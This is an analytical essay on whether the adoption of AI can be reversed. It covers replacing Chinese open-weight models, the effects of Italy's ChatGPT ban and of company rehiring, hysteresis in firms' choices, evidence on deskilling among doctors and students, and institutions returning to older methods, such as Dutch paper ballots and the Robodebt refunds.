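In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee had called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the warning as saying that removing the models once they are established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

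The evidence in the chairs' foreword that replacement takes years and billions of dollars comes from hardware. To replace a radio on a cell tower, a crew has to travel to the tower and climb it. For AI models, the foreword says only that replacement can take months. The delivery company DoorDash told investigators that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models at a cost of at least $5,000 each. It also gave the most specific estimate of replacement time. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that, according to DoorDash, replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, while most other uses could move almost immediately. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) also reports that the six months applied to a single model.

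DoorDash's six months is a forecast, and the company had an interest in appearing able to leave. The Pentagon's six-month forecast was too short by a few weeks. But even if DoorDash needed twice as long as it forecast, it would finish in a year. The rental platform Airbnb is a larger user. Its customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Volume is a poor guide to the difficulty of leaving, though, because one connection to a model can carry all of that traffic. The difficulty depends more on how many other programs rely on that model's answer format and how much testing a replacement needs.

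The chairs argue more convincingly that the models would be hard to find. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product it sells. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Anysphere's customers could not have removed a Chinese model they didn't know they had. A nationwide removal could take years even if each replacement took weeks, because somebody would first have to trace every copy. The chairs recommend a standard for recording where models come from and a list of the AI components in each product, which would shorten the search.

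Even a quick switch away from the Chinese models could be expensive. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, and the chairs concede that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility together. A company that switched would therefore pay more every year or accept a worse model, and a longer deadline would only delay this.

### Going back to older tools: Italy in 2023

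On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. Italian programmers had to return to search engines, manuals and forums almost immediately.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italians' output after the ban with the change among programmers in other European countries over the same period, and subtracted the second from the first to remove the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a weekend. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

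Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a rise in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so some Italians probably regained access to ChatGPT. The recovery therefore does not show that the programmers had readjusted to their older tools. Part of the two-day loss may have been time spent working out how to get around the block.

Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), also casts doubt on the size of the fall. It covered more than 36,000 users, over four times as many as the earlier paper, and measured the quality of their code as well as the quantity. During the ban, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code than expected from the comparison group, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. The later paper deserves more weight because of its larger sample and better measure of output, and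 it does not support the idea that taking AI away halves what programmers produce.

Both papers describe a mild test. ChatGPT was four months old and mostly answered programmers' questions in a chat window. The older tools were still available, and everyone had used them the previous autumn. A team that lost access to AI agents after years of giving them whole tasks would be left with search engines and a large body of code that no one on the team had written. Older software can also become unusable while nobody needs it, for instance if its supplier stops fixing security holes or the firm starts storing its data in another format.

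### Giving the work back to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its new AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, through a pilot scheme for remote workers, so that customers could always reach a human.

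Klarna added some people for the conversations that AI handled badly and gave AI more of the rest, though many people took the change as a retreat from AI. In November 2025 the company estimated that its assistant did the work of 853 agents, more than before the change. These are Klarna's own figures, and they are estimates of work, not counts of how many people lost or regained a job.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its AI-related job cuts more fully, but on a smaller scale. In July 2025 it told 45 customer-service workers that it no longer needed their roles, after introducing a voice bot that it said had cut calls by 2,000 a week. The workers' union disputed this, saying call volumes were rising and the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer calls. In August the bank admitted its assessment had been wrong, apologised, and let the workers choose whether to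 keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

That reversal was easy because it came within weeks, when the bank still had the workers' names and the workers still knew the job. Neither company had to rebuild a department from nothing, as the insurer would after several years with AI. Customer service is also relatively easy to restaff, because many people have done it before and a new agent can learn the work in weeks, whereas a radiologist takes years.

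### Why the change can outlast its cause

Hysteresis explains why timing matters so much. In an invented example, a firm pays people 100 a year to do a task. Adopting AI has a one-time cost of 60 for installation and testing. Going back would have a one-time cost of 300 for recruitment, training and a period of running both arrangements. The firm looks five years ahead and, for simplicity, does not discount future money.

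If the firm still uses people, it will pay 500 over the five years. Switching to AI would cost 60 plus five times AI's yearly cost, so the firm adopts AI if that yearly cost is below 88. Once the firm has adopted AI, going back to people costs 300 plus 500, or 800, so it abandons AI only if the yearly cost exceeds 160. Between 88 and 160, the firm keeps whichever it already uses.

| AI's yearly cost | A firm that still uses people | A firm that already uses AI |
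|---|---|---|
| 80 | Adopts AI (460 against 500) | Keeps AI (400 against 800) |
| 120 | Keeps people (500 against 660) | Keeps AI (600 against 800) |
| 170 | Keeps people (500 against 910) | Returns to people (800 against 850) |

Suppose AI costs 80 a year when the firm adopts it, and the supplier later raises the price to 120. People would now be cheaper by 20 a year, and the firm would not have adopted AI at this price. But having adopted it, the firm rightly keeps it, because going back to people would cost an extra 200 over the five years.

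By the same arithmetic, preventing adoption can take a much smaller tax than reversing it. If AI costs 80, a tax of slightly more than 8 a year would stop the firm from adopting it, but once the firm has switched, it would take a tax of more than 80 a year to make it switch back. A firm that looks only one year ahead adopts AI only when it costs less than 40 and abandons it only when it costs more than 400, so managers under pressure for quick results are slow to switch in either direction.

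Spending on an exit in advance narrows the gap between the prices at which a firm adopts and abandons AI. If the firm pays 10 a year to keep a few people in practice, and this cuts the cost of going back from 300 to 100, it will abandon AI at a price of 110 instead of 160. But it will also adopt AI only at a price below 78, so it would no longer adopt it at 80. A requirement to keep an exit open would therefore deter some firms from adopting AI.

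Real firms are even slower to drop AI because they don't know next year's price. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Avinash Dixit showed that even small one-off costs can produce considerable hysteresis when prices move unpredictably. A firm that pays 300 to stop using AI wastes the money if AI gets cheap again, so it waits to be sure the price will stay high.

The figure of 300 also varies. At the Australian bank it was close to zero after a month. It rises as former staff take other jobs, and it would jump if many firms tried to rehire at once. An order from above can override the calculation, as at the Pentagon, where no change in price prompted the move. A private firm that gave up AI on its own would still have to compete with rivals that kept it.

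### A model in which work never returns

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) reaches a similar outcome in a different way. In its mathematical model, work that has gone to AI does not return to people even though switching back is free.

The model gives each candidate for a task, human or AI, a risk-adjusted cost of C + λR, where C is the ordinary cost, R measures the risk of using that candidate, and λ is how much the organisation cares about risk. For people, R includes mistakes and absence. For AI, it combines unreliability, breaches of regulation and damage to reputation. The organisation gives the whole task to the candidate with the lowest total, and has no reason to split it unless there is a tie.

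The result about automation then takes one step. Suppose that AI's risk-adjusted cost has fallen below a worker's. If AI's cost never rises again and the worker's cost never changes, AI remains cheaper for good, and a cost-minimising organisation never gives the task back to that worker. Banerjee and colleagues call this the irreversibility of automation, though they stress that it depends on these conditions:

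- AI's risk-adjusted cost never goes up.
- The cost and risk of human workers stay the same.
- No rule or other constraint requires people to do part of the work.
- Switching costs are negligible.

"Irreversibility" is a confusing name for this, because the organisation could go back at any time at no cost. It stays with AI because the reason for choosing AI still holds. In hysteresis, the change persists after the reason has gone. The two accounts therefore predict different responses to a price rise. If people cost 100 and AI goes from 80 to 105, an organisation in the substitution model returns the work to people immediately, while the firm in the earlier example keeps AI until its price passes 160. How firms respond to a price rise or a run of serious errors would be good evidence of which account fits better.

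The first condition looks the most fragile. AI has tended to get cheaper for a given level of ability, but its cost in Banerjee and colleagues' model includes legal and reputational risk, which a new liability law or a public failure could suddenly raise. Prices can rise too. The House Homeland Security Committee describes Chinese developers as selling at heavy losses, with state support, and starting to demand separate agreements from some large commercial users. The second condition also seems doubtful if automation spreads, because displaced workers might accept lower pay and become cheaper than AI again. Banerjee and colleagues leave these wage effects out of their model and do not test it on real firms.

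The paper lists what would have to change for work to return to people: better-skilled workers, riskier AI, new regulation, or switching costs large enough to matter. Switching costs are an odd inclusion, since they give an organisation that already uses AI another reason to keep it. In the model, if a law reserves a fifth of a task for people and AI is cheaper, people get exactly a fifth, because the law creates no incentive to give them more.

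### Do data centres make AI harder to remove?

Technology companies have spent enormous sums on data centres and committed to paying for more. In its report for the quarter that ended in November 2025, the American software and cloud company Oracle listed $248 billion in leases that had yet to begin, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Commitments of this size do not necessarily make AI irreversible.

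Money already spent on a building is a sunk cost, which nobody can recover, so it should have no bearing on whether to keep using the building. The same is true of the hours the Pentagon's developers spent making agents for Claude, which were gone whether or not the department switched to another model. But the hours they would need to make new agents were a reason not to switch, because staying with Claude would avoid that work.

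Whether a lease adds to the cost of reversal depends on its terms. If a company must pay rent until 2045 whether or not the computers run, removing AI doesn't change the rent, so the rent isn't a cost of reversal. If the company can leave early for a fee, the fee is a cost of reversal, but it goes to the landlord, so society as a whole loses less than the tenant does. Society's loss depends on what else people can do with the building, the chips and the power connection. Some of the chips could run weather models or other scientific computing, but there is probably not nearly enough such work to use them all.

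Sunk spending still helps to keep AI in place, because it affects prices. The firm in the earlier example was about to abandon AI at 170 a year. If its supplier needs only 60 of that for electricity, staff and upkeep, and the rest goes towards chips and buildings it has already bought, the supplier would rather accept 150 than lose the customer, and at 150 the firm stays. Even if the supplier went bankrupt, the firm might keep using AI, because creditors would sell the data centres cheaply and the new owners, having paid less, could charge less. Many of the fibre-optic cables laid in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s similarly carried traffic for new owners after the original ones had failed.

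The spending also creates groups that would lose from a reversal, such as shareholders, lenders, and towns that rely on the tax revenue, and they would probably lobby against it. But the effect on prices weakens as the equipment ages. Companies typically write off AI chips over about five or six years, so a lease of 15 to 19 years outlasts two or three generations of them. Before each new generation, the owner must decide whether the expected income justifies buying again. A government that wanted less AI would find owners easiest to persuade just before they bought new chips and hardest just after.

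## Can people regain skills they have handed to AI?

An organisation can give work back to people only if it can find people who know how to do it. Experienced staff may be out of practice, newcomers may never have learned, and in the extreme case nobody anywhere remembers how. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "deskilling" for the erosion of an ability someone already has, and "never-skilling" for what happens when AI does the work through which a beginner would have acquired it.

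A senior radiologist whose skill has faded mostly needs the practice that AI displaced, for instance on old scans with confirmed diagnoses. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes this kind of loss as the easiest to notice, because earlier assessments record what the person could do. It is also the simplest to repair in principle. A young radiologist who never learned to read scans needs a teacher, supervised cases and probably several years. If no living person can teach the skill, somebody has to work it out again from textbooks, stored scans and experiments, and may not succeed.

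### Do experienced doctors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for spotting adenomas at the end of 2021. From then on, the centres used the software only on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

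The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so its size is quite uncertain, but the drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

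Budzyń and colleagues list many reasons for caution. The most serious is probably that Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may therefore have differed from the earlier ones in ways not reflected in their age or sex. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it the previous autumn. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials of such software have exaggerated its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working unaided. But the figures would look the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University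 of London, also warned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

If AI did cause the decline, lapsed attention seems a more likely explanation than lost ability. Three months is a short time to lose a skill after 27 years of practice, and the doctors were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. Attention should recover much faster than ability, but the study could not test this because the doctors kept using the software until the end.

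*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that did remove the software. The researchers followed 13 doctors at three clinics before, during and after their use of AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. This measure is rougher than the Polish one because doctors estimate the size during the examination and no laboratory has to confirm what they found.

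| Share of 5,013 colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the software is gone. Their results fit that explanation, but they also fit no deskilling at all, because nobody measured how well the doctors could work unaided during the AI phase. The trial could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which might have hidden a decline.

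A longer study from Japan found no decline either. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, and only some of the colonoscopies used the software. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving at unaided colonoscopy, and those with low rates showed no significant change.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. There is even less evidence about recovery. Only Pedersen and colleagues appear to have taken AI away from working doctors and kept measuring them. Those doctors had used it for months, and nobody seems to have tested experts who gave it up after ten years.

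### What beginners fail to learn

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign students to use it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each session, the students practised maths problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without any help. During the practice, one group also had a chat interface much like ChatGPT, built on GPT-4. A second group had a tutor built on the same model, with instructions, partly from teachers, meant to protect learning. A control group had no AI.

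In Bastani and colleagues' working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students with the plain chat interface scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the control group on the exam. Students with the plain interface often asked for solutions and copied them, and they did not notice that they had learned less. The experiment took place at a single school, and the exam came straight after the practice. The results are good evidence that copying answers from AI wastes a study session, but the experiment did not measure how quickly the students could have caught up.

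*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in adults after only about ten minutes. In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these, against 74% in the control group. Part of this gap was an artefact, because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, the researchers selected participants with a test given before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

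People who reported using AI mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups. Ten minutes is also too short a time to forget how to do fractions. The answer-seekers may have scored lower because they had not just practised on 11 problems, as the control group had, or because some were annoyed to lose the AI's help.

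Other experiments have mixed results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, but again participants had chosen for themselves whether to ask. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people answered questions about a task after losing access to AI. They did no worse than those who had never had it, and less educated participants did slightly better, but the questions were about the task they had just finished and did not require them to do a new one. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a multi-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy immediately after using AI declined from week to week. The study had no group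 without AI, so boredom could also explain the decline.

All of these tests measure what people can do soon after they lose access to AI. To measure recovery, researchers would have to let the same people practise without AI for some weeks and then test them again. Very few such studies exist.

Learning with AI doesn't always leave people worse off. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the past records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with detection software did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. The sample is very small, but the result is plausible because the software only marks suspicious spots, and the trainee still has to steer the camera, look and decide. Someone who gets a finished solution from a chatbot has no such steps left to practise.

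Beginners also stop learning if nobody hires them. In American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. How much of this AI caused is disputed, but even a temporary gap in training has long effects. Suppose a region has 30 radiologists who can read stroke scans unaided. Each works for 30 years, so one retires every year and a newcomer replaces them. The region stops training people for ten years because software reads the scans, which leaves 20 radiologists. It then starts training two people a year, and each takes five years to qualify. Five more radiologists retire before the first newcomers qualify, leaving 15, and after that the number grows by one a year. The region is back to 30 radiologists twenty years after it restarted training, which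 is 30 years after the pause began. All of the original radiologists have retired by then, so a pause that long would have left nobody to train newcomers.

### Relearning, reteaching and rediscovering

Someone who once had a skill usually regains it faster than a beginner acquires it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus demonstrated this in 1885 by learning lists of meaningless syllables and later relearning them. After a month, relearning still took about a fifth less time than the first learning had. Meaningful knowledge lasts much better. In 1984 Harry Bahrick published tests of 733 people who had studied Spanish at school, some of them half a century earlier. They forgot a lot in the first three to six years, but what remained after that stayed roughly stable for decades. Neither study involved AI or anything as complex as reading a scan, but they give some reason to expect that a radiologist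 who has relied on software for ten years would relearn to read scans unaided faster than a beginner would learn.

The US Navy has brought back celestial navigation, a skill it had largely given up. Navigators find a ship's position from the angles of the sun and stars above the horizon, using a sextant, an almanac and an accurate clock. The Naval Academy announced in 1998 that it would drop its course because satellite positioning made the skill seem unnecessary. It began teaching the subject again in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite system.

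The Navy could easily bring back celestial navigation because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, since its graduates need it for their licences, and the almanac was still in print. The Navy also restored only part of the training it had dropped. The old course had been among the Naval Academy's most demanding, while the midshipmen of 2015 got a few hours of introduction, which is enough to understand the method but probably not to cross an ocean with it.

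The United States lost the skill of making Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. Production had ended by about 1990, and when the government wanted more ten years later, most of the people who had made it were gone and the records were incomplete. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process, but the product was faulty. According to a 2009 account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, they eventually discovered that the material needed an impurity in one of the original ingredients that modern purification was removing. The original workers had not known this either, so even an excellent manual would have left it out.

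An AI system that displaced a skill could also help to teach it before people switch the system off. In the Turkish experiment, the tutor at least did no harm. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that earlier studies of assistants that hold back answers had shown only that they can prevent loss of skill, not that people learn more with them than without AI. A plan to learn from the AI is also useless if the AI has suddenly become unavailable or nobody trusts it.

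### A model in which skill never comes back

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that a society can lose a skill to AI in a practically irreversible way. In their mathematical model, H is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and D is delegation, the share of tasks that people give to AI. Capability changes over time as follows:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

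The part before the minus sign is learning. It is proportional to a learning rate, α, and to 1 − D, the share of tasks that people still do themselves. Learning is slow when H is close to 1, because an expert has little left to learn, and when H is close to 0, on the assumption that people need some skill to build on. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, stands for schools, books and anything else that lets people start from nothing. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

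In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and when others around them delegate. This can create a vicious circle, in which people who delegate become less capable and so have more reason to delegate.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 time steps at different levels of K. Average human capability stayed above 0.8 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. They place the threshold at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply, though it ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92 when they changed the other settings. They call the threshold a hypothesis because the evidence so far is about how fast people forget, not whether a threshold exists.

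The 0.85 threshold deserves little weight. In the equations, full human capability remains stable until K reaches 1. The lower threshold appears only in the simulation, where random fluctuations push some people into dependence at lower values of K. Everyone in the simulation also starts with a capability of about 0.8, and a different starting point would probably move the threshold. To find K for real systems, Park and colleagues divide an AI's score on four well-known tests by that of human experts, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and later models at 0.94 to 0.96. Test scores are not a good guide to K, because by that measure most professions would have been heading toward collapse for years.

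Their claim about irreversibility is easier to check, since it follows from the first equation. Suppose that people stop using AI altogether, so that D = 0. The forgetting term disappears, leaving

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

To find how long recovery takes, separate the variables and use the identity

1/[(H + ε)(1 − H)] = [1/(H + ε) + 1/(1 − H)] / (1 + ε)

Integrating from a starting capability H₀ to a later one H₁ gives the time

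t = ln{ [(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀)] / [(H₀ + ε)(1 − H₁)] } / [α(1 + ε)]

When ε = 0.01, H takes ln(102)/(1.01α), or about 4.6/α, to rise from 0 to 0.5, and about 1.3/α to rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

Park and colleagues give the timescale of recovery as 1/(αε), which is 100/α. With α = 0.05, they conclude that raising skill (H) from 0 to 0.5 takes about 2,000 time units, but the model's equation gives 92. Their figure is based on the initial learning rate, whereas learning in the model speeds up as people gain skill and is already ten times as fast at H = 0.1. Elsewhere in the paper they report a recovery time of 77.8 units, almost exactly what the equation gives for a start at H = 0.01.

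Whether a lost skill takes weeks or centuries to rebuild therefore depends mainly on the learning rate, α, rather than on the small value of ε. Dividing α by ten makes recovery take ten times as long, while dividing ε by ten, to 0.001, raises the time only from 4.6/α to 6.9/α. Park and colleagues use three very different values for α.

| Where Park and colleagues use α | Value | Time from H = 0 to 0.5 | Time from H = 0.2 to 0.5 |
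|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits to school, colonoscopy, navigation and flying | 1.0 | 4.6 units | 1.3 units |
| Simulations | 0.05 | 92 steps | 27 steps |
| Fit to school scores in 15 countries | 0.013 | 352 years, if α is per year | 103 years, if α is per year |

The paper never states the unit of α, the learning rate. In the separate fits, time is measured in sessions, weeks or months depending on the skill, so a learning rate of 1.0 would mean a different speed in each. The missing unit doesn't affect those fits because they use only the forgetting term, but for the same reason they don't measure how fast people relearn. For example, the colonoscopy fit attributes the Polish drop in detection entirely to forgetting over 12 weeks and leaves out anything the doctors learned from the colonoscopies they still did without AI.

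Park and colleagues also write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their own simulation settings, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, give much shorter recovery times. Suppose a society starts with a capability of H = 0.8, delegates everything for ten years, then stops using AI. If each time step is a year, capability falls to 0.59 and takes about 20 years to return to 0.8. If each step is a month, capability falls to 0.02 but recovers in about eight years, because learning is also faster. With weekly steps, recovery takes a little over two years.

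Recovery would take centuries if α were 0.013 a year and people had lost nearly all their capability. But the fit that produced this value also puts the forgetting rate at 0.004 a year, so people would lose only about 4% of their capability after a decade of complete delegation.

The value of 0.013 comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted the model to 102 average maths scores from 2003 to 2022, using the share of each country's population on the internet as a stand-in for delegation. This is poor evidence about AI. Students sat the 2022 tests before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so none of the scores can reflect its use. Internet access also doesn't measure how much maths people hand to machines. The average score fell 28 points over the whole period, but 17 of those were lost between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. The model's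 close fit is less impressive than it looks because scores differ far more between countries than they change within one, so a forecast of no change would also fit well. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such data cannot establish a cause.

In their model, capability stays low because people keep delegating. As long as AI is better than they are, they have a reason to go back to it, much as work stays with AI in Banerjee and colleagues' model because AI remains cheaper. A group that could agree to stop delegating, and keep to it, would recover its skill. Recovery is impossible in the model only if H = 0 and ε = 0, meaning that nobody has the skill and there is no way to start learning it, although the engineers who worked out how to make Fogbank again managed something close to such a recovery.

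The assumption that unused skill decays towards zero may also be wrong. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) presents a model in which delegation pulls a person's skill towards a set level, which can be above zero. This fits Bahrick's Spanish students better, though the paper describes its equation as a modelling choice and not a finding about how people learn. Under this model recovery can be much faster, since someone whose skill falls only to 0.2 needs less than a third as long to get back to 0.5 as someone whose skill falls to zero.

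### How much practice without AI is enough?

Park and colleagues simulated whether regular practice protects people's skills. At K = 0.9, people who do 20% of their tasks without AI end up with an average capability of 0.305, against 0.159 without such a rule. That is 92% more, but still well under half of the 0.8 they started with, which contradicts the paper's claim that 20% practice preserves the majority of human capability. It is also below 0.5, which the paper treats as the minimum for resilience. Capability passes 0.5 only when people do 40% of tasks themselves. Frequent AI failures have a similar effect in the simulation because they force people to practise, but a hospital would do better to schedule practice than to rely on outages, which could happen during an emergency.

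These percentages are subject to all the model's uncertainties, and no experiment has tested them. Aviation offers a precedent for the policy, though not for the percentages. In 2013 and 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that airlines let pilots fly by hand more often when the workload is low.

The Polish doctors' results cast doubt on quotas for unaided work. After the software was introduced, they still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than one day a week, yet their detection rate fell. AI may not have caused the decline. If it did, frequent unaided practice did not prevent it, possibly because doctors who miss an adenoma usually don't find out. Practice on recorded examinations with known findings would give them that feedback and show the hospital whether their unaided skill was declining. Hospitals can't safely rely on doctors to judge this for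 themselves, since the Turkish students who had copied their answers from AI did not realise that they had learned less.

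## Can institutions take back functions they have given to AI?

A working office needs more than skilled staff. Suppose a city lets an AI system decide housing benefit claims and, over the next six years, closes the department that used to decide them. If the council then votes to end the arrangement, the vote can take effect overnight, but the city will have no department to decide the claims of the several hundred people still waiting.

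Even if the old caseworkers came back that morning, somebody would need the legal power to sign their decisions. In many countries, repealing a law does not revive the one it replaced, so the council may have to grant that power again. The caseworkers would also need a new procedure, because the old manual refers to forms and benefit rates that no longer exist. If the AI system stored a score for each claim but no reasons, nobody could explain its past decisions to a tribunal. The council removed the department's salaries from the budget years ago and would have to take money from something else to restore them. Landlords, claimants and judges, who are now used to answers within seconds, would also have to accept a newly appointed official's decisions.

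Each of these tasks delays another. The city can't advertise the jobs until it has the money. It can't train the recruits until it has a procedure, and the procedure will probably be poor until the recruits have tried it on real claims. The repeal takes a day, but rebuilding takes at least one budget round, a recruitment drive and a long period of avoidable mistakes.

### Back to paper ballots

The Netherlands took voting back from machines that most of its voters had used. The supplier Nedap had 95% of the Dutch market for voting machines, according to the National Democratic Institute's *Netherlands*. The institute, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, also writes in *Electronic Voting Project Management in the Netherlands* that suppliers had too much control over the technology and the standards it had to meet. In October 2006 a citizens' foundation called We Do Not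 Trust Voting Computers published a report showing that someone with brief access to Nedap's machine could change the result of an election.

A government commission recommended paper ballots on 27 September 2007, finding that officials could hardly check results held in a computer's memory (DutchNews, *Red pencils to return to polling stations*, 2007). Four days later, in a case the foundation brought, a court in Alkmaar withdrew the approval of all Nedap machines (both dates are from EDRi's *Electronic voting machines eliminated in the Netherlands*, 2007). The Register (2007) wrote that Utrecht would vote on paper the following week. According to the institute's *Re-evaluation of the Use of Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*, parliament withdrew the regulation under which the ministry had approved machines on 21 October, and within a year of the commission's report the government had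 decided to return both voting and counting to paper.

Germany had less to undo because only 39 electoral districts used voting machines in the 2005 federal election, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009). In March 2009 the country's highest court ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without specialist knowledge, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009). The machines used in 2005 did not allow this, but the ruling does not ban all voting computers. The Federal Returning Officer, who oversees national elections, notes that the law permitting them still stands, so a machine that met the court's test could be used.

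Several things made these returns to paper easy. Both countries' laws treated machines as an optional substitute for ballot papers, so a complete paper procedure was still in force when the machines lost their approval. The housing department in the invented city had no such procedure. Elections also rely on temporary workers, whom local authorities recruit and instruct for each election, and a person can learn in an evening how to count ballots. Nothing else depended on the machines, because a parliament can seat its members regardless of how officials counted the votes. Paper also made the result easier to accept, since anyone could watch the count.

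The Dutch ministry did not have to recover the expertise it had left to its suppliers, because paper ballots did not require it. An institution that wants to regain authority over an AI system while continuing to use it would have to recover that kind of expertise. Paper ballots took longer to count, however, and the National Democratic Institute notes that some groups of voters have difficulty with them.

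### What the Robodebt refunds could not restore

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to demand repayment from people it had supposedly overpaid. The software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the software divided the yearly income by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

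A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and correctly claim benefits in the second half. Robodebt's software would average that income over the whole year, count A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when the person had earned nothing, and calculate a debt the person did not owe. Staff had previously been able to ask employers about such discrepancies, but under Robodebt recipients had to prove the agency wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old.

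The government could stop the scheme without passing a new law because existing law had never allowed it. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid, with the government's consent. In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. A class action brought another A$112 million, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

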